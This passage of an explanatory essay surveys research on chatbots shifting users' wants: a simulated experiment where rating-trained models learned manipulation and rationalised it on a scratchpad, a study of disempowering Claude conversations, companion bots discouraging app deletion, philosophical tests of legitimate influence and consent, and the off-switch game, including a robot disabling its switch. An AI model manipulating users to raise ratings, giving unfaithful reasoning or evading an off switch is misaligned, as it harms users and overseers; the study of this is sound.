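No real person gave up a trip, though. Another language model wrote the customer's messages, so the experiment shows which tactics the ratings rewarded, but not that a person's wants would have changed. In the conversations about trying something harmful, the researchers measured behaviour (whether the simulated user went ahead) rather than wants. They also made the harmful act turn out pleasantly for the user in the short term, which raised later ratings, and they acknowledge that this was unrealistic.

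Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because it would be expensive, and perhaps unethical, to give real people a chatbot that was learning to encourage drug use. Their argument holds even if most people don't resemble the simulated users, as long as a small minority reward harmful replies in some situations. That seems likely, given how well people respond to flattery.

They also had the chatbot write its reasoning on a private scratchpad before it answered. There, it almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, even when the details of the case made this hard to believe. The researchers warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is poor evidence of whether the chatbot meant well or harm. But the results do suggest that asking a trained model to explain itself would be a weak safeguard.

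The experiment provides little evidence about long-term planning, because most training used conversations of only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried longer horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. They attributed this to their training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. They found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the experiment can't show how often current chatbots behave this way. That also depends on how heavily developers rely on users' ratings and what else they train for.

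### A week of real conversations

A study of real users can look for signs that they are giving up their own judgement, though it can't control what they want or how a chatbot learns. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify the conversations and produce summaries, so that nobody had to read individual users' messages. On a test set, over 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale of severity.

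Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation if her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They looked for conversations that could disempower a user in each of these ways. A chatbot might confirm a user's belief that her coworkers are spying on her, which could distort her view of reality. It might tell her that her partner is a narcissist she must leave, so that its moral verdict replaces hers. Or it might write every message she sends him, so that it acts in her place.

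The researchers rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above 0.01%. When they included moderate cases, the overall rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% for software development.

These figures measure what a conversation might do to a user. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had happened. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in a sample of that size. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by the chatbot and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

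The researchers found no case in the December sample where a user's value judgements had become distorted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their method relied largely on users expressing regret or resentment in the same conversation, so it is best at finding influence that people soon reject. A user who sends a cruel message may regret it within the hour, but one who has gradually come to share the chatbot's view of what she should put up with in a marriage will probably feel that she has learned something and express no regret. The method would miss her, as it would miss Alice, who ended up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

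Some users who asked for a verdict may still have been using their own judgement. People ask friends what to say to an ex-boyfriend, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. But a friend usually knows both people and will hear about it if the advice goes wrong, whereas the chatbot had only the user's account.

The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-ups was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion, and in those where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of those signs were expressions of regret. This sample therefore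 seems to have contained some distorted value judgements, unlike the December one.

People choose which conversations to rate, so the ratings don't cover all users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. But the pattern fits what Carroll and colleagues describe. A man who now believes that his neighbours are spying on him, and thinks the chatbot helped him see it, has good reason to press thumbs-up. A developer training on his rating would reward the reply that misled him. The man who regretted his message pressed thumbs-down, so a developer could use his rating to correct that reply.

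Sharma and colleagues then tested a model trained to predict which replies people will prefer and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to select the best ones. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The model therefore didn't strongly favour such replies, but developers couldn't rely on it to remove them.

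Signs of potential disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or people with such problems may have begun to rate more of their conversations. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. They didn't follow the same people over time, so the rise doesn't show that any individual became more dependent.

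### Relationships that last

A person's wants usually change over months or years, not within one conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that chatbots may have more influence on people who feel they are in a relationship with them. Such a relationship needs a shared history, some mutual dependence, and a feeling that the other couldn't be replaced. A chatbot provides little of this if it forgets everything after each conversation, but more if it remembers a user's divorce and books her train tickets, whether or not it feels anything.

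Kirk and colleagues worry about what they call social reward hacking, in which an AI system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise its short-term score, such as conversation length or the number of good ratings, but harm her long-term well-being. This can happen without either the system or the user intending it. They quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot character without wanting or expecting to, after hours of talking to something that never got tired or took longer to reply. They also note that chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

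They distinguish two effects of such a relationship. It can change what a person wants or how well she thinks the system is providing it. A woman who has grown fond of her chatbot may come to prefer evenings at home with it to evenings with friends. Or she may still want to see her friends but rate the chatbot highly out of loyalty. A developer who saw only her ratings and hours of use would be pleased in either case. But in the first case her wants have changed, as Sledge's did, while in the second only her report has, as with Underhill.

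Their paper is a conceptual argument and contains no measurements. Much of the research it draws on consists of single-session experiments. Such experiments showed long before today's chatbots that people respond socially to machines, but they can't show what happens in the second year of use. Kirk and colleagues therefore call for studies of people using AI systems in ordinary life. Some users of existing AI companions report less loneliness, while others report dependence.

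To detect a change in wants, researchers would have to ask people what they cared about before they began using a chatbot and again many months later. They would need a comparison group, since people also change for other reasons, such as moving house or getting older. They should also check whether new preferences lasted once participants had accurate information and had spent time without the chatbot. Otherwise they might mistake a belief like Marta's about meat, or a reliance like hers on the menus, for a change in wants.

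Even a study that did all this would show only that people's wants had changed. If one woman had lost interest in her friends and another had lost interest in cigarettes, it would record a change in both.

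## Which changes in a person's wants are acceptable

Most people would be glad about the woman who lost interest in cigarettes and sorry about the one who lost interest in her friends, presumably because cigarettes are bad for people and friends are good for them. But a machine that relied on this distinction would need somebody to write a list of good and bad wants. Several philosophers and AI researchers have therefore looked for a test that depends on who approved of a change or how it came about, whatever the person ended up wanting.

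A machine that deals with people cannot avoid influencing them, so it could not obey the simplest rule, a ban on all influence. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people's wants change for many ordinary reasons. Teenagers care more than adults about novelty and the approval of friends, and older people increasingly care about close relationships. People who choose between two things often come to like their choice more and the other option less. The wording of a question can also affect what people prefer. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If a machine asks the retired man whether he would prefer the bus or his railway, the order of the words may affect his answer.

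### A shepherd in the city

A shepherd named Owen gives up his flock at seventy and moves to a city flat to be near his daughter. He hates the noise and misses the hills. A machine could operate on his brain overnight so that he enjoyed the traffic, the crowds and the flat, much as CelestAI altered Lars to enjoy being a pony. The operation would be safe, and Owen would be cheerful for the rest of his life.

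The machine could ask Owen beforehand and operate only if he says yes. This protects the present Owen, who may feel that a cheerful city-dweller with his memories would be a poor replacement for him. But even if his consent is fully valid, requiring consent beforehand seems too strict as a general rule. A boy who hates reading wouldn't agree to become a reader, and a bigot seldom asks to lose his prejudice. The test also lets an early decision outlast the reasons for it. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If her doctor then told her that the diet was harming her, the assistant would still have to follow her earlier decision.

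A person can end up much worse off by his original standards even if the machine asks for his consent at every step. Suppose it spreads Owen's operation over a hundred nights and asks him each evening whether to continue. Each step gives him 10 points of comfort. By his original standards, the first step takes away 1 point of what he cares about, the second takes away 2, and so on up to 100 for the last, so he would want to stop after about ten steps. But the machine asks the man he has become by that evening, who has got used to the earlier changes and thinks the next one will take away only 1 point. He says yes a hundred times. By his original standards, he has gained 1,000 points of comfort and lost 5,050 points of what mattered to him.

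Owen would avoid this if he could bind himself at the start to stop after ten nights. But then his original self would overrule a later self who wants to continue, which is what asking at every step was meant to prevent.

### Approval that the change produces

Owen might wake up after the operation and say it was the best thing that had ever happened to him. Parents rely on a similar test when they tell a child she will thank them one day for her piano lessons. The test works fairly well there because lessons don't guarantee thanks, and plenty of adults still resent theirs.

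Later approval is useful evidence only if people are less likely to give it when a change was bad for them. Suppose that moving to the city, with no operation, is good for half of all retired shepherds. A year later, 80% of that half are glad they moved, and so are 30% of the rest, who have talked themselves into it. If Owen is glad, the chance that the move was good for him is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

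which is higher than the original 50%. After the operation, nearly everyone is glad whether or not it was good for them, so the chance stays at 50%. Owen's gladness tells us that the operation worked, but not whether anyone should have performed it.

Some people would reply that his gladness matters in itself, not as evidence of something else, because the new Owen is the one who has to live this life. Even so, the test can't restrain the machine. A slightly different operation could make Owen love living in a cupboard, and he would approve of that too. A more thorough operation is also more likely to pass the test, since Owen might complain if the machine left him with some longing for the hills, but not if it removed that longing as well.

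The machine could instead reverse the operation for a week and ask Owen, who would then remember both lives, whether he wanted it redone. His answer would count for much more. But he would be answering with his old wants, so this is a better-informed form of approval beforehand. It also works only if the machine can reverse the operation.

### Changes that would have happened anyway

People who move house usually settle in to some extent. If Owen would have grown fairly fond of the city on his own within a few years, perhaps the machine should be allowed to make him that fond of it, but no fonder. This test doesn't depend on Owen's approval at any time, so the machine can't pass it by making him approve.

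But what would have happened anyway may be bad. Without help, Owen might start drinking heavily, and a machine that had to let his wants develop naturally couldn't interfere. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing course includes addiction, discrimination or violence. They suggest choosing a comparison to suit the setting, such as a human tutor for a teaching system. This is sensible, but the result then depends on who chooses the comparison, as with Bob's news feed. It may also be impossible to say what a man who has talked to a chatbot every day since childhood would have wanted without it.

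### Eight definitions of success

In their dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues turned several of these ideas into objectives a machine could maximise. The objectives differ mainly in which of a person's changing scores they count.

| Definition | What the system maximises | Does it permit bad influence? | Does it forbid good help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person scores it at the time | Yes, if it makes later scores higher | Not usually |
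| Final reward | Every step as the person scores it at the end | Yes, even more freely | Not usually |
| Initial reward | Every step by the person's original standards | Sometimes | Yes, it ignores any later change of mind |
| Natural shifts reward | Every step by the standards the person would have had without the system | Sometimes | Yes, it can't help people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, using only plans that leave the person's wants on their natural course | No | Yes, often everything except doing nothing |
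| Myopic reward | Only the next step, as the person scores it now | Sometimes, as with clickbait | Yes, help that takes several steps |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of standards that the designer picks | Depends on the designer's choice | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that leave no version of the person worse off than doing nothing | No, by the person's own possible standards | Yes, often everything except doing nothing |

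Click-driven recommender systems maximise something close to real-time reward, and chatbots learn something close to final reward from users' ratings. Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward because it judges everything by what people would want after extrapolation.

Optimizing initial reward can be unsafe, even though a system that ignores a person's later wants seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. If an AI assistant pushes him into it, he will hate being a poet and score every further step at −10. The assistant judges his life by his original ambition, so it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there however miserable he becomes.

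Initial reward can also trap someone in a bad state. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifted back to his former views, it would pull him away from them again. Retraining the system periodically might not help, because while Bob remained a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

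Owen's case gives different answers under different objectives. Suppose he scores each month in the city as follows.

| | After the operation | Without the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's original standards | −4 | −2 |
| Owen's altered standards | +8 | −6 |

The original Owen is unhappy in the city, but he would rather be unhappy than altered. He scores a year without the operation at −24. Under real-time reward, the operation scores −4 for the first month and 8 for each of the next eleven, for a total of 84. Under final reward it scores 96, so the machine operates under either objective. Under initial reward the operation scores −48, so the machine leaves him alone. It also leaves him alone under myopic reward, which counts only the first month, −4 with the operation and −2 without. If his wants would otherwise have stayed the same, natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward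 lead to the same result. With a privileged reward, the designer chooses which Owen's wants count.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues proposed themselves, asks every version of the person. A plan π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the total that the person could expect to give the plan in condition θ, and Θ is the set of conditions that some plan could bring about. Among the plans that qualify, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The operation fails because the original Owen would score it below doing nothing. A better pair of windows would pass if both Owens liked quiet.

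Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always qualifies. The conclusion may be right, but the reason is incomplete, since ParetoUD won't choose doing nothing if another plan is better for one version of Owen and no worse for the rest. The problem arises when the versions disagree, and a superintelligence would make it much worse. If it could put Owen into almost any condition, Θ would include a version of him who detests double glazing, and that version would have a veto over the windows even though nobody intends to create him.

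Carroll and colleagues conclude that a designer must choose between being too cautious and making hard judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They take some comfort from ordinary life, where people help their friends without a theory of whose wants count.

### Wants about wants

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model lets people score what happens to them but gives them no direct way to score a change from one set of wants to another. Owen may care more about such a change than about the noise. He could wish he didn't hate the city, because his daughter notices that he is unhappy, or he could be glad he hates it, because he thinks a man who stopped missing those hills would be shallow.

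In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on the distinction between wanting something and wanting to be moved by that want. He describes a drug addict who craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, and another who has the same craving but no preference about which of his desires he acts on. A doctor who removed the craving would be helping the first addict get the outcome he wanted, but not the second, who had no preference.

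On this view, the operation helps the Owen who wishes he liked the city and wrongs the Owen who is proud of missing the hills. A machine that measured only their unhappiness would treat both the same way. It is therefore better to ask Owen what kind of man he wants to be than whether he would like to feel happier, since both would presumably say yes to the second question.

But a machine that can alter Owen's wants can also alter his wants about wants. A slightly longer operation would make him love the city and be proud of loving it. Frankfurt, writing about responsibility, thought it didn't matter how a person came to identify with his desires. Many philosophers have rejected this because of cases like Owen's longer operation. A machine using Frankfurt's test would have to consult the wants about wants that Owen had before it began to influence him, and these may be hard to identify in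 a man who has used AI systems for years.

### Three people who came to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert, but the friend he went with loved it, and he suspects he is missing something. He listens carefully for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system suggests a long run of videos about it, and he becomes obsessed within weeks.

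Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Since both end up loving jazz, the difference must be in how they came to love it. She suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have gone to her first meeting freely, but the cult then worked to undermine her ability to leave. Finley's case falls between the two. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't set out to like jazz either, and the company behind the recommender had its own reasons for keeping people watching.

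By this test, the overnight operation on Owen is illegitimate, because he sleeps through it and can't direct any of it. The machine could instead find him an allotment, a choir and a neighbour's dog to walk, and he could drop any of them whenever he liked. After two years he might love the city as much as he would have after the operation. If we judged the two methods only by the wants he ended up with, we couldn't distinguish them.

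Antidepressants act directly on the brain, as the operation does, but they can pass Ammann's test because a patient can usually discuss them with a doctor, see how she feels and come off them gradually. Changes that nobody can stop halfway are harder to judge. People who have a child can't change their minds a year later, yet few would call the love they come to feel illegitimate. Ammann accepts that her test would forbid some changes with good results. If a button could make everyone peaceful at once, she would reject it unless the process gave people a way to back out. She offers the account as a starting point and allows for degrees of legitimacy and borderline cases.

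Daniel doesn't love jazz yet, so he must have some other reason for going to concerts. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people like him act on "proleptic reasons", which rest on a partial grasp of something they hope to value properly later. Daniel can see his friend's delight and hear that something is going on in the music, and that is enough to make going to another concert reasonable.

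Callard's account also helps explain what went wrong during Owen's hundred nights. Daniel and Owen both agreed to every step, and what they cared about changed. But each concert taught Daniel something about jazz, which he used to decide whether to go to the next. Owen learned nothing about the city, and he kept agreeing because each operation had weakened his reasons to refuse.

The line between learning and altering isn't always clear. Elsa would probably say that the cult had taught her to hear jazz properly. To show that she was wrong, someone might have to say what there is to hear in jazz, and a machine that made such judgements would again be deciding which wants are good.

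A superintelligence could also satisfy Ammann's test while controlling the outcome. It might offer Owen the choir and the allotment because it had predicted that either would make him give up the hills for good. He could still leave the choir at any time, but the machine would have predicted that he wouldn't. A stricter version of the test could require the machine to tell him its aim. If it said, "I suggested the choir because I think it would make you happier here," he could at least object to that aim as well as to the choir.

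### Choosing for a self who does not exist yet

Even with full information about the operation, Owen may be unable to imagine loving the city. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Every vampire you meet says it's wonderful, but you can't know what it's like without becoming one, and by then you would have a vampire's tastes.

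Paul argues that people can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and deciding which they prefer. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Owen can answer that honestly. But if he says yes out of curiosity, he has agreed to find out what the new life is like, which is weaker support for an operation he can't reverse. Paul's critics reply that people can learn a good deal from others who have made the same choice. That would help Owen predict how much he would enjoy the city, but he still wouldn't know whether to judge the operation by his present standards or his new ones.

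Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, takes up that problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person should judge each option by a weighted average of how his past, present and future selves would value it. In a simplified form,

V(option) = Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(option)

where Uᵢ is how self i values the option and wᵢ is the weight that self receives. The weights add up to 1. Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everyone. He argues that past selves can earn some weight, for example if the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. If Owen spent forty years building up a flock so that he could end his days on the hill, that may count for something even after he has stopped caring about it.

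Let w be the weight given to Owen's original self and 1 − w the weight given to his altered self. Using the monthly scores from earlier, the operation is worth −4w + 8(1 − w). Without it, only the original Owen exists, and his life is worth −2. The operation is better if w is below about 83%, so the original Owen's scores outweigh the altered Owen's only if they count more than five times as much.

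A more powerful machine could make the altered Owen score his life at 80 instead of 8, and the original Owen would then need a weight of nearly 98% to prevent the operation. For any fixed weight below 100%, enough installed enthusiasm would outweigh his objection. This isn't much of a problem for the kind of choice Pettigrew had in mind, such as whether to have a child, because parents can't set how happy they will be. If a machine designs the future self, that self's weight should probably depend on how the machine produced him. Pettigrew's method would then need a test like Ammann's before it could give an answer.

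### A man who sets his own likes

In Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" (1997), the narrator ends up with full control over what he enjoys. When he is twelve, a brain tumour floods his brain with a natural painkiller and makes him happy almost all the time. The treatment that cures him also destroys the cells he needs to feel pleasure, and he spends many bleak years without any pleasure. As an adult, he receives an artificial replacement for the lost tissue, based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he enjoys nearly everything any of them enjoyed. The researcher who treats him then gives him control over the device, so he can set how much he likes a particular piece of music or kind of face.

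Most of the tests give him little help in deciding what to like. He approved of the treatment beforehand, but he wanted only to enjoy things again, which doesn't settle whether he should like Bach. He will approve of whatever he chooses afterwards. If nobody had intervened, he would have gone on enjoying nothing. By Ammann's standard his situation looks ideal, since he directs every change and can reverse it the next day.

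Egan's narrator still has very little to base a choice on. Daniel had an inkling that jazz was worth the trouble, but the narrator can make anything seem worth the trouble by changing a setting. He can ask which tastes would suit a job or a marriage, but his reasons for caring about those also depend partly on his settings. Self-direction therefore seems to need some wants that stay fixed while the person considers the others. The narrator's original tastes would have come from his parents, his friends and chance, none of which he chose either, but they would have given him a starting point.

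### Five limits at once

Since each test fails in some cases, a designer might combine several. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints. The system should limit conflict among the person's passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. It should avoid a result that he regrets too much at the end. It should limit how far it moves his wants from a baseline. It should not make the factual beliefs behind his wants less accurate. When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open.

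The constraint on regret, which they call reflective endorsement, is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is everything that has happened, θ_T is what the person wants at the end, and D measures how unhappy he is with τ by those final standards. This is approval afterwards, and Owen's operation passes it easily. The operation also passes the limit on inner conflict, because it removes the struggle between his daughter and the hills, and the one on beliefs, because it tells him nothing false. If the machine is confident about what makes him happy, the rule about options may not apply either. The limit on influence then has to do nearly all the work.

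Kanwal and Tran measure influence at time t as the distance between what the person could be expected to want under the system's plan and under the baseline:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under the plan], E[θ_t under the baseline])

The proposal caps both the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period and its value at every step. The second cap is meant to limit how fast wants may change, but as written it limits how far Owen's wants may move and hardly affects their speed. Suppose his love of the hills, scored from 0 to 100, would otherwise stay the same, and the maximum is 10. An overnight fall of 10 points would be allowed, but a drift of one point a month would break the rule in the eleventh month. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much Δ changes from one step to the next.

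The formula also compares averages. If Owen started at 50 and the system was equally likely to push him to 90 or 10, the average would still be 50 and the measured influence would be zero, although he would end up 40 points from where he began. A designer could avoid this by comparing the full range of likely outcomes.

These faults can be fixed, but setting the limits is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave open the maximum, the total budget and the baseline, which they say depend on both evidence and values. They also suggest that requirements should get stricter as a system gains influence over people, so a spelling checker would have more freedom than a companion that talks to Owen every evening.

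### What developers tell their chatbots

AI companies have already had to choose some rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It says that acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection", which is a test of idealised approval. A programmer who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the constitution treats the case differently if she has said that she wants to improve. This distinction gives weight to something like Frankfurt's wants about wants.

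Other clauses use other tests. The constitution says Claude should respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview", which relies on what the person approves of now. It also judges the process of influence, listing flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive. Askell and colleagues also hope that people will leave conversations "feeling better off". Alone, this would be a test of approval afterwards, which flattery could pass because a flattered user feels better off too, but they pair it with a concern for long-term well-being.

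The clauses can conflict. If Owen talks to Claude every evening and stops going to the choir, he has chosen this himself and probably feels better for it, but he might not endorse it on reflection. In a similar case, the constitution says Claude should support the person while showing that it cares about his having other support. The constitution generally favours judgement over strict rules, though it says this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. When a system weighs several tests, a trick that defeats only one of them is less likely to work. But an outsider who read Owen's conversations would struggle to tell whether Claude had broken a rule.

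OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 27 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) contains red lines that apply wherever OpenAI's models are used. One bars using them for "manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". This is a process test, since it forbids a way of influencing people whatever they end up wanting. The document also aims to maximise users' autonomy within the limits of safety, which gives weight to what they approve of now. Both companies say that their models don't always behave as the documents intend.

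The red line clearly covers a political party that uses a chatbot to mislead voters. It fits less neatly when a chatbot's training has led it to influence people without anyone using it to manipulate them. OpenAI came closer to covering this case in a February 2025 summary, which says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". But nobody had given an agenda to the simulated travel agent that asked about the weather in New York. A rule could cover that case if it depended on whether the customer would still have taken the question as advice had he known why the chatbot was asking it.

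## What makes consent valid when the one asking is far more capable

The customer who wanted to fly to New York never agreed to let a chatbot talk him out of it. If he had, its question about the weather would not have wronged him. A person who consents gives up a claim against someone else. Consent doesn't make the act a good idea, and it covers only the person's own claims. Letting a neighbour drive your car doesn't waive the claims of a cyclist he knocks over.

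A person's consent, like her stated preferences, matters both because it is evidence of what would suit her and because some decisions are hers to make. A machine that knew her very well might learn little from her answer, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide for her.

Imagine a superintelligence asks Hazel, a 68-year-old piano tuner, to let it upload her, which will destroy her brain. People often consent to proposals from someone more capable. Most patients, for example, know far less than their surgeon. But a patient can get a second opinion from another surgeon, and no surgeon can predict how she will react to every sentence he might say. Hazel could get a second opinion from an equally capable adviser only if somebody built another superintelligence.

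### Meeting the conditions on paper

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of "informed consent" in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In the first, a patient intentionally authorises a procedure that she substantially understands, and nobody else controls her decision. In the second, she gives whatever agreement the rules of a hospital or court require. Either can happen without the other. A girl of fifteen may understand her operation but be too young to sign for it, while a confused adult may sign without understanding the procedure. CelestAI's rule required consent only in the second sense, so Lars could give it while drunk.

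The usual conditions for valid consent are capacity, information and freedom from control by others. Capacity is the ability to take in the relevant facts, weigh them and reach a decision. It is a threshold, and whether a person meets it doesn't depend on how capable the other party is. An estate agent who understands the market better than Hazel still needs her agreement to sell her house, and she doesn't lose her capacity when a more intelligent machine is the one asking.

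But her judgement varies from day to day, and the machine can choose when to ask. Suppose she would refuse on 99 evenings out of 100 and agree on the other, perhaps after a fall or a quarrel with her son. If the machine asks every evening, and each evening's answer is independent of the rest, the chance that she agrees within a year is

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

A person might pass a doctor's test of capacity on the evening she agrees to a superintelligence's request. But the machine can ask again after every refusal, and she can't take back her agreement once she gives it. If it could predict her moods, it would only need to ask once, at a time when it expected her to agree.

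The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that choices can be more or less voluntary, and that riskier and less reversible choices should have to meet a higher standard of voluntariness. By this standard, someone who wearily says yes has validly consented to a second helping of pudding, but not to having their mind uploaded.

The information condition is also easy to meet without achieving its purpose. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that people consent to an act as it is described to them. Hazel might agree to "your mind will go on running in a computer" and refuse "the scanner will destroy your brain", although both describe the same procedure. A machine that never lied could try thousands of accurate descriptions on a model of Hazel and use the one most likely to win her over. Requiring it to disclose more facts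 might not help, because it would still choose their order and emphasis. O'Neill thought patients should be able to get more information when they want it and to withdraw their consent. Hazel could ask as many questions as she liked, but she couldn't withdraw her consent once the scanner had finished.

Faden and Beauchamp divided influence into coercion, manipulation and persuasion. Coercion relies on a threat that a person can't reasonably resist. Persuasion offers reasons she can accept as her own, and Faden and Beauchamp held that it never takes control away from her. Manipulation is any influence between the two, such as deceiving her or playing on her fears.

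Their view of persuasion seems right when the persuader might fail. It is harder to accept if a machine can find good reasons for any conclusion and Hazel always accepts them. Each reason might be true, and she might be glad to have heard it. But the machine could have led her to refuse by giving her different true reasons, so her answer would reveal the machine's goal but very little about whether uploading would suit her.

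### What an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. As in an assistance game, the robot tries to do what is good for the person but is unsure what that is.

Let the plan be worth +10 to Hazel with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot can't tell which, but Hazel can.

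| What the robot does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks Hazel, who is free to refuse | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Asks after making sure she will say yes | +10 | −10 | 2 |

Asking is worth 4 more than acting outright because Hazel stops the bad plan. If U is the plan's value to her, and she always decides correctly, the advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is

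Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0)}

In this example the two quantities are 6 and 4, so Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. Even a robot that is almost certain of its plan gains a little by waiting for her answer.

If the robot secures her agreement in advance, by persuading her or by choosing the right evening, she will approve a bad plan as readily as a good one. The expected value then falls back to 2, the same as if the robot had never asked. More generally, if she approves every plan with the same probability q, asking is worth 2q, so if she decided by tossing a coin, it would be worth 1. Her answer has value only if she is free to refuse and more likely to refuse when the plan is bad.

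A robot of this kind has no reason to guarantee a yes, because doing so would lower its score by 4. But if a machine were scored on the number of people it uploaded, asking honestly would get it an upload 60% of the time, while guaranteeing a yes would get it one every time. Both machines might ask Hazel in the same words.

Hazel may also make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, for good and bad plans alike, asking is worth 6 − 10e. That is 5 if she is wrong one time in ten and 2 if she is wrong four times in ten. If she were overly cautious, refusing every bad plan and half the good ones, asking would still be worth 3.

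Now let p, which is at least a half, be the probability that the plan is good, and keep the possible gain and loss at 10. Asking is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot should ask only if

e < 1 − p

The AI should ask Hazel only if she would be wrong less often than it would. If it is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), it should ask her only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. A superintelligence that was right 99% of the time would ask her only if she was wrong less than 1% of the time.

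Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool. Hazel isn't a toddler, but the formula treats someone who lacks capacity the same as someone who is merely less accurate than a very accurate machine. It measures only how useful her answer is and leaves out the fact that the brain is hers.

Their own model of human error is more forgiving about serious matters. The probability that a person lets the plan go ahead is

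P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / b))

where b measures how prone she is to error. At b = 5 she wrongly approves a plan worth −1 about 45% of the time, but one worth −10 only about 12% of the time. People probably do take more care over buying a house than over choosing lunch. But they have bought houses before, or know people who have, whereas uploading would be both momentous and unfamiliar. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have about the plan. It finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics, so a designer could include people who do worst on the biggest decisions.

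A designer might try to protect Hazel by keeping the robot unsure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the robot more reason to wait but, beyond some point, makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions.

Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what she wants only from her answer. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and then decide. A superintelligence that had read Hazel's letters and listened to her for a year could probably predict her answer, so it would gain almost nothing by asking. A rule protecting her refusal would then have to be based on her right to decide.

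### Questions an ant could not answer

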